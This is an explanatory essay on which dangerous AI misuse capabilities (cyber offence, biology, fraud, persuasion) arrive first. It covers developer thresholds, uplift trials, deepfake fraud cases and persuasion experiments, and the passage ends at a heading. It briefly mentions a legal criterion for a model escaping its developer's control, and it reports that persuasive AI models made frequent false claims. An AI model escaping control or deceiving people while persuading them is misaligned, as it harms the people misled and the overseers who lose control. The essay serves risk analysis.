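# Which dangerous AI misuse capabilities arrive first, and whether cyber offence is the earliest

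## What it means for a misuse capability to arrive

A misuse capability is something an AI system can do that helps a person deliberately cause serious harm. For example, a model that writes software can also search other people's software for flaws, and a model that explains laboratory methods to students can also explain them to someone who wants a weapon. AI companies, governments and outside researchers have spent several years trying to work out which of these capabilities would come first, because the order affects which defences people need to build soonest.

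Which misuse capability arrived first depends on what is measured, so different answers can all be right. By the thresholds at which leading AI developers tighten their safeguards, biology came first, in 2025. By laboratory trials, biology had not clearly arrived. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed multi-stage laboratory work. Police files suggest that fraud came first, and fraud using deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people) had already reached eight-figure sums, according to *State of AI*. Cyber offence comes first if the measure is how much of a whole attack AI has carried out by itself.

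### Uplift and thresholds

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than with the tools otherwise available, such as an internet search. Companies use different baselines to measure it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, compares a model with the tools of 2021. Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, according to a survey of company policies by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon's baseline therefore rises as public tools improve each year, while OpenAI's stays fixed.

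The effect of uplift also depends on who receives it. Helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while helping experts can make possible an attack that nobody could have mounted before. OpenAI uses this distinction in its two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle for a biological threat through connected equipment without human involvement.

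Each of these levels is a capability threshold, a degree of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance and at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeds a certain level must have stricter protections against misuse and theft.

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as over a threshold because its tests cannot rule that out, even though they have not shown it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, applies this reasoning to Astra, a model then still in development. Preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyber, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security requirements.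 Such a designation depends partly on the model and partly on the tests, which give fewer clear negatives as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reported the same problem in February with its threshold for automated AI research, where ruling a model out had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's "High" threshold also means different things in different domains. For biology, OpenAI asks what a novice could do with the model's help. For cyber, it does not consider novices but asks whether the model removes bottlenecks to scaling up operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. So if biology crosses High before cyber does, the two have met different standards, and the gap in dates is less informative than it seems.

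### The domains compared

Four domains matter for the comparison: cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, the planning of conventional attacks, and fraud and persuasion.

In cyber offence, an exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. An n-day is a flaw that is already public or fixed but still open on systems that haven't been updated. The difference matters because nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum's survey treats discovering zero-day exploits as a major marker of danger, while attackers with n-days need only find someone who is behind on updates. The term "open-weight model" applies in every domain and means a model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

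Developers do not monitor the four domains equally. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry together, cyber, and AI's capacity to improve itself. It removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed society-level remedies. Meta has a threshold for widespread economic damage from scaled-up fraud and scams, but lists it under cyber. OpenAI has no category for help with bombings or shootings, and an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give such conventional threats similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses because AI makes persuasive material so cheap to produce.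 Such gradual change is hard to detect with a threshold. Where a company has set no threshold, AI-assisted fraud and conventional attacks could do a good deal of harm without ever "arriving" by that measure.

### The attack chain

An attack chain is the series of steps an attacker must complete in order, from preparation to harm. If the steps are independent of one another, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step:

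P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a chain has six steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five steps but only a 5% chance at the sixth. The overall chance of success is 0.9⁵ × 0.05, or about 3%. An AI system that makes the five easy steps certain raises the overall chance only to 5%. A system that improves only the hard step, from 5% to 50%, raises it to about 30%.

| | Each of five easy steps | Hard step | Whole chain |
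|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 3% |
| AI perfects the easy steps | 1.0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| AI helps with the hard step | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 30% |

Help with one step can multiply the overall probability of success by at most one divided by that step's starting probability. The limit here is about 1.1 for an easy step and 20 for the hard step. A model can therefore perform very well on most of a chain and barely change the danger. This is the reason for separating partial capability, meaning useful performance on some steps with people or other tools needed for the rest, from full capability, meaning useful performance on every step that the attacker could not otherwise complete.

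Real steps are seldom independent. An attacker skilled enough to pass the hard step will probably pass the easy ones too, which makes the overall chance of success higher than the product of the separate chances. In the example, if everyone who passes the hard step is certain to pass the others, the overall chance is 5% even without AI. The calculation also assumes only one attempt at each step. Someone who can make 14 independent attempts at a step that works one time in twenty has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, so the overall chance depends heavily on how easily an attacker can try again after failing.

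The probabilities depend on the attacker as well as the task, which CSIS illustrates with a useful picture it calls the distance to harm. A gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the result would be. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs include expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, a state or criminal organisation with many and a lone novice with few, and AI adds some of the missing ones.

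Help that raises the chance of completing a hard step to 0.5 makes a novice much more likely to succeed, but does nothing for a laboratory that already completes the step nine times in ten. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so if one step remains impossible even with AI, help with the others hardly matters. AI can explain uranium enrichment, for example, but an ordinary person still has no centrifuges or fissile material. AI advice on design or procurement might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry. On this view, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm, which is a stricter condition than doing well at an impressive task.

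### Five kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence of arrival to get is a test score. Evaluators ask a model expert questions or set it to work in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. A high score shows that the model can do that task under those conditions, but not whether the task was the hard step for anyone. Scores can also understate or overstate what a model can do in practice. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people later find better prompts and tools that get more out of the same model. CSIS points out that a safe test cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory or a classified network, so success in a test may not carry over to the real setting.

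Developers use both test scores and judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, with no automatic pass mark. A decision that a model has crossed the threshold shows that people with close access to it thought the risk serious enough to justify stronger safeguards, but outsiders often cannot tell how much of that decision rested on evidence and how much on caution. Company policies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote those policies, concedes that these ambiguous terms leave developers to use their own judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve such policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries like aviation and nuclear power.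 The scores ran from 8% to 34%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, though the paper acknowledges that low marks may be natural in so young a field. Companies also revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did in May 2026 for novel chemical and biological weapons, so the date on which a model crosses a threshold depends on the version in force at the time.

Only a controlled trial with people measures uplift directly, by comparing those who have the AI system with those who do not. The result depends on which step the trial covers. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Odds are not probabilities; if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean a little over half of the AI group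 did. The 153-person trial tested work at the bench and found no significant effect. These results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different steps, and they are roughly what one would expect if novices fail at the bench. However, a trial of that size can miss a modest benefit, and it did not test models released afterwards.

Evidence of real use comes from police files and companies' reports on banned accounts. It shows that someone with bad intentions thought the system worth trying, but not that the system helped. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, mentions a case in India in which people consulted AI models about making harmful compounds such as ricin. The consultation alone does not show that they got further than they would have with a search engine. Known cases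 are also a skewed sample, because a company can monitor what customers do on its own servers but not what someone does with an open-weight model on a laptop.

The last kind is large-scale harm, for which a usable threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It comes from California's law on frontier AI (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) and the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have since adopted it for AI-enabled terrorism. The casualty figure is only a legislative choice. An earlier draft of the California bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the figure at more than 100 people, and New York's original version set it at 100 or more, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's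 *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Both laws count only harm from a single incident, which affects which capabilities count as arriving first. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion and never reach the threshold, while one computer attack costing $1 billion could come right up to it. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A billion-dollar intrusion in which AI did much of the work would therefore meet the damage threshold but fall outside the legal definition if human hackers directed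 it closely. Both laws also exclude information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which in effect writes the baseline for uplift into law.

If investigators traced harm on this scale to help from an AI system, there would be little doubt that the capability was real, but the harm would have come too late to serve as a warning. The absence of such harm does not prove that the capability is absent. Casper says that there has been no major biological or chemical incident so far, but this could also be because people able to carry out such an attack did not want to, or because someone stopped them in time.

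## What was expected to come first, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024 there was little serious misuse of AI to study, so people preparing for it had to guess which capability would arrive first. In 2018 the main candidates were hacking, drones and propaganda. The leading fear was fake text in 2019 and biological weapons by 2023.

Some of this change came from new evidence, and some came from switching between two questions, which capability will come soonest and which would be worst. People deciding what to defend against have to consider both. If AI-assisted fraud is certain to cost $100 million next year, and an AI-assisted weapon has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage within three years, the expected loss from the weapon is $10 billion, a hundred times the loss from fraud. The weapon should get more attention, even though fraud will almost certainly come first. Readers can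 easily mistake such a list of priorities for a forecast of the order of arrival.

### Digital, physical and political threats

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) aimed to give the first comprehensive account of how people might use AI to do harm. The 26 authors drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They sorted the threats into digital (such as hacking and phishing), physical (such as drone attacks) and political (such as surveillance, propaganda and fake video).

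"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted "early and enthusiastic deployment" of AI in cybersecurity by both attackers and defenders, and its reasons were mostly economic. Skilled hackers are scarce and expensive, so attackers have a lot to gain from automation, and criminal groups had adopted earlier technologies quickly, for example by taking ransom payments in bitcoin. Attackers also face a trade-off between sending a crude message to millions of people and spear phishing, which means writing a convincing message for a single victim. A system that could research victims and write to each of them would largely remove that trade-off.

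The evidence for this was thin. Researchers at ZeroFox built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests and persuaded many people to click on a link. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest between programs that attacked each other and defended themselves, but the winner did poorly against human experts. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case, but noted that investigators would struggle to tell an AI-written phishing email from one produced by a person or a simple script. A lack of known cases after 12 months would therefore not have shown that the respondents were wrong.

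The physical threat already existed in part without AI, since Islamic State and Hamas had used drones flown by people. The authors expected autonomous drones to let one person do more damage, and defences to lag because drones were cheap and widely available while protection against them was expensive. On political threats, they thought authentication was still ahead of forgery, but that people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking.

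The 2018 paper considered the largest harms the least likely, because governments and large companies have the most to lose and would adopt new defences first. The harms it expected first were therefore nearly the opposite of those it considered worst. Its example of a very large harm was an attack on a facility for weapons of mass destruction, rather than the use of AI to make such a weapon. Biological weapons had no heading of their own, and the paper discussed biology mainly for lessons in how scientists can handle dangerous research.

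### Fake text and the release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but withheld the full version because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. All of these involve deceptive or abusive text, which made sense for a model that could only write. GPT-2 was also not very reliable, because it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time on familiar topics, could do badly on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

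OpenAI released the model in stages so it could look for misuse of each version before publishing a larger one. Larger versions have more parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

In August OpenAI still thought it plausible that misuse of the third version of GPT-2 would change its plans for the fourth, but it found no such misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained what the company had looked for in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They divided potential attackers into people with few skills, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and highly skilled groups such as those backed by states. They watched online forums with a history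 of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to understand little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

This was a rare case in which people forecast misuse and later checked their forecast. The fear seemed premature, at least during the nine months that OpenAI watched for misuse. However, its staff could see mostly public activity, and they acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminal groups might be working out of sight. They thought these attackers were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model.

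GPT-2 is an example of a partial capability. It could write the text for a disinformation campaign, but someone still had to discard the bad samples, and it was difficult to get consistently convincing messages without much human oversight. Solaiman and colleagues expected somebody eventually to build an easy public interface for producing text at scale, which would let unskilled people misuse the technology, but they found it hard to predict when. OpenAI itself launched such an interface, ChatGPT, in late 2022.

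Withholding GPT-2 could not have worked for long either. Other researchers had already reproduced it, and one group published a similar model partly to show that it could be done.

### The turn to chemistry and biology

Expectations began to change again with a drug-discovery experiment in 2022. The researchers used a generative model that proposes molecules and a scoring system that normally rewards useful ones and penalises those it predicts to be toxic. They changed the penalty for toxicity to a reward. In under six hours, the system generated about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

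The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, makes clear that nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. The experiment therefore did not show that they were toxic, or that anyone could make them in quantity or use them as a weapon. The system helped only with design, which was already complete for the known agents. The new structures might matter more to a state laboratory with skilled chemists than to a novice.

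Biology became prominent in Washington in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he put misinformation and propaganda among the short-term risks, which were already present or about to be. He classed large-scale destruction through misuse of science, "particularly in the domain of biology", as a medium-term risk, which he expected within two to three years. He also listed cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology as medium-term concerns, but gave no order among them.

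Amodei's evidence on biology came from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They examined whether AI could supply the expertise that some steps in causing biological harm require and that people cannot find through Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei argued from a straightforward extrapolation that, unless developers added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He described the findings only in general terms and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders could not check how close the models were to filling in every step.

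The extrapolation rested on three trends that, in his account, multiply together. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. That works out as follows:

- Low estimate: 2 × 1.4 × 2, or about 6 times a year
- High estimate: 5 × 2 × 2, or 20 times a year

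Even if every trend held, the increase could be anywhere from roughly 30-fold (the low estimate over two years) to 8,000-fold (the high estimate over three). A larger problem is that these figures measure what goes into a model, while the forecast was about whether a model could supply particular pieces of expert knowledge. The testimony gives no estimate of how much more computing each missing step would need. If some steps depend on practical skill that nobody has written down, more computing might not help much with them.

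Amodei told the senators that the medium term posed the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity" (Bloomberg News, *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons*, 2023). This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it merges how soon a risk will arrive with how severe it will be. He expected misinformation to come first, and biology stood out because it was both fairly close and potentially catastrophic.

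Also in 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. They held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe and suggested ideas for carrying out an attack, according to a summary by RAND, an American research institute.

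The briefing was weak evidence of uplift, though it made the threat vivid. Casagrande was an expert who could tell good answers from bad ones, which a novice could not do as well. He brought ingredients rather than a finished pathogen, so the demonstration left out assembly, where a novice might well fail. There was also no comparison with what he could have found without a chatbot. The box did show that somebody could gather the ingredients, which is as much a weakness in the control of materials as a fact about AI.

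### The first trials of attack planning

Two trials published in January 2024 added the missing comparison between people who had a language model as well as the internet and people who had only the internet. Experts judged both groups' work. Both trials tested planning and knowledge on paper, with no laboratory work.

The first was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND. A dozen small teams playing attackers spent several weeks planning a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Plans written with the help of a language model were not significantly more viable than those written without one. The long exercise was more realistic than a quiz, but each team produced only one plan, which left very few to compare. Because one unusually talented team could shift its group's average, the trial could have detected only a very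 large effect.

OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Their tasks covered the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the accuracy of their answers out of ten. Accuracy scores averaged 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

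That result is weaker reassurance than it sounds. Each half of the trial compared about 25 people with another 25. With groups of that size, and the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations.

An effect that large would mean that the average person with GPT-4 outscored nearly four-fifths of the people without it. A smaller real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

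The two trials suggest that models available in 2023 did not transform the planning of a biological attack. They provide little evidence about smaller effects or about the models of 2026, which are far more capable and which later researchers have tested in laboratories as well as on paper.

### The case for cyber at the end of 2024

Officials were paying attention to biology by this time, but the 2018 economic argument for cyber still held. Brundage and colleagues had also listed features that make a task suitable for AI, including an accurate simulation, quick signals of progress and plenty of data on how people succeed at it. Much of hacking has these features. An attacker can copy a piece of software and test an exploit against it in seconds, whereas a biologist may wait days for the result of an experiment. This is a reason to expect cyber capabilities soon, regardless of how much harm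 they would do.

In February 2024, the Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* examined whether generative AI could help hackers, by phase of attack and type of attacker. This breakdown is useful because "cyber" covers many different activities. Fluent phishing messages might help a criminal who writes poor English but not an intelligence service with its own linguists. That service could benefit greatly from help finding new software flaws, which would be of little use to a criminal who didn't know how to exploit them. Under this approach, cyber offence has no single arrival date, because AI may become useful at different times for different tasks and attackers.

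Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was more concerned with damage. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published in December, proposed six tripwires, meaning capabilities that should oblige a developer to have strong protections in place:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
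- helping a state with moderate resources to develop far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- raising the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself.

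To get on the list, a capability had to pose either a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. This requirement excluded some of the harms most likely to come early. Karnofsky gave fraud as an example of a threat that might fall short, since banks would respond to the first incidents by spending more on detection, and could use AI for this.

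He compared a biological catastrophe with Covid-19, which cost trillions of dollars, and a cyber catastrophe with NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. He thought annual losses might reach tens of billions of dollars if such exploits became much more common and defenders could not keep up. Software makers could also use the same capability to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. He therefore thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for cyber than for some of the other risks.

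Karnofsky required that a capability "might emerge relatively soon", but he gave no dates and did not put the six in order of arrival. He thought AI might learn to automate AI research before other kinds of research, because its experiments give fast feedback and need little physical presence. The same reasoning applies to finding software flaws, although he did not use it to rank cyber ahead of biology. His damage estimates are also compatible with cyber coming first.

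Most tests in 2024 consisted of relatively easy questions, so he proposed that developers also design "limit evals", the hardest tests practical to run. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon.

| | What was expected soonest | What was considered worst | Time frame | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Early use of AI in hacking | Attacks on weapons facilities, judged least likely | Technology plausible within five years | Hacking needs scarce, expensive labour |
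| OpenAI, 2019 | Fake and abusive text | No ranking | None | GPT-2 could write fluent text cheaply |
| Amodei, 2023 | Misinformation | Among misuse risks, large-scale destruction, especially through biology | Two to three years for biology | Extrapolation from partial success in 2023 |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | No order given | Chemical and biological weapons ahead of cyber | "Relatively soon" | Damage from past pandemics and cyberattacks |

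These four opinions were not independent. Brundage led the 2018 report and then worked on the release of GPT-2. Amodei co-wrote the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement before he testified for Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. People who work closely together may share mistakes as well as good information, so their agreement that biology deserved special attention is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. Amodei did at least make a forecast specific enough to check, which was that without safeguards a particular capability would arrive between July 2025 and July 2026.

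## Fraud, fake media and persuasion, 2019 to 2026

If a capability arrives when it is first used against real victims, there is a strong case that deception came first. In 2019, OpenAI was watching for misuse of GPT-2 and finding little. That same year, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone call from someone he thought was his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, believed that software had imitated the boss's voice. Outsiders have only the insurer's word for that, but by early 2024 criminals had used fake video to steal about a hundred times as much from a single company.

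Political persuasion has developed differently from fraud. In experiments, AI now changes people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, but most covert campaigns known to have used it reached few people. Fraud and persuasion should therefore be judged separately.

### How AI makes scams cheaper

Scams take a lot of labour, because the scammer has to find a victim, make contact, build trust, overcome doubts and collect the money. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run cryptocurrency scams from compounds where trafficked people are forced to work, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, which summarises the FBI's annual report on internet crime. A language model can do some of the writing these workers do at very little cost, in any language and at any hour.

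The FBI describes criminals using AI at several steps of a fraud. They use chat generators to write emails that sound like a company's chief executive, and to script the profiles and conversations in romance scams. They use cloned voices to back up a written request with a phone call, or to imitate a relative in an emergency. They promote fake investments with generated videos of celebrities and executives. Some job applicants use deepfake video in online interviews, apparently more to get into an employer's computer network than to earn a salary. In those cases, as with phishing, deception is the first step of an intrusion.

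Lower costs also change which people are worth targeting. An attempt pays if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of success, L is the amount the scammer would gain and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a scam works on one person in a thousand and brings in $2,000 each time. An attempt is then worth $2 on average. If the conversation takes $10 of somebody's labour, the scammer loses money, but if software can hold it for ten cents, the scammer can profitably try it on everyone. AI could therefore increase fraud without making any single message more convincing.

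Collecting the money is harder to automate, because the money has to pass through banks or exchanges that can block the transfer. In 2025 an FBI team that works with banks tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million, or 58%.

### The Hong Kong video call

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a confidential transaction. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee suspected phishing. The criminals then invited the employee to a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

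The fake video helped with the hard step, which was convincing the employee. The written message had failed to do that, and a careful person might check such a message with a video call.

The technology did not have to be very good. The police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings, and that the fake colleagues hardly interacted with the employee. People still had to choose the company, invent the transaction, set up the accounts and move the money. A partial AI capability was enough for a $25 million theft because the criminals could already do the rest.

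The share of the loss attributable to AI is less clear. Criminals were impersonating executives by email long before deepfakes, often successfully, and this group might have found another victim without the video. But the evidence that AI helped deceive this victim is unusually good, because the same person doubted the message and then believed the video call.

### What the fraud statistics measure

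The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3, counted AI separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Combining the AI figures that PPC Land gives with the totals by crime type from IC3 shows how unevenly the mentions are spread:

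| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 4% |

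IC3 counted a complaint as involving AI only when the person complaining mentioned it, so the figures depend on what victims noticed. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks they may be too low. The 1% figure for business email compromise supports this, because writing a plausible business email is one of the easiest uses of a language model, and a victim would have no way of telling that a criminal had used one.

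The $893 million could also be too high. Someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading platform" might well mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals used none. Investment fraud, where this is most likely, accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Where criminals did use AI, the figure includes the whole loss, not just the part they could not have stolen without it. The total therefore covers losses in complaints that mention AI, and it could be well above or well below the losses that AI caused.

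A larger estimate has the same weakness. The Consumer Federation of America put 2025 losses at $148 billion for all online scams and crimes and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation adjusted the FBI's data to allow for unreported crime. It seems to have scaled up the AI figure by the same factor as the total, which would not correct errors in how complaints were labelled.

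The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion is much easier to measure in a trial than fraud, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation but cannot ethically defraud them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a text conversation with one of 19 language models. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

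On average, the conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The experiments also tested what made a model persuasive, which affects who could misuse one:

- Increasing the computing power used to train a model tenfold added about 1.6 points.
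- Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.
- Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.
- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because much of the worry about AI propaganda has been about messages tailored to each voter. Training mattered more. The researchers had a small open-weight model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching a far larger version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive system and avoid the large AI companies' safeguards.

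Persuasive models also made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they had tested would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. But the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than before.

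### AI against expert persuaders

None of this showed whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

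| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

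The trial therefore shows only that the AI was more persuasive in text chat, a medium that rewards typing speed, than strangers who could not paste in prepared text. Canvassers can usually use their voice and face, which the trial did not allow. But much real persuasion and fraud takes place in text chats, where a real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down.

In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between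 the AI and the fundraisers is much more certain.

Cost may matter more than the difference in skill. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a typical ten-minute conversation. An AI that only matched their skill, at a tiny fraction of the price, would appeal to a campaign or a criminal. The donation trial is the closest of these experiments to fraud because it measured whether people handed over money. However, giving up to £1 to a well-known charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger.

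### From a trial to an election

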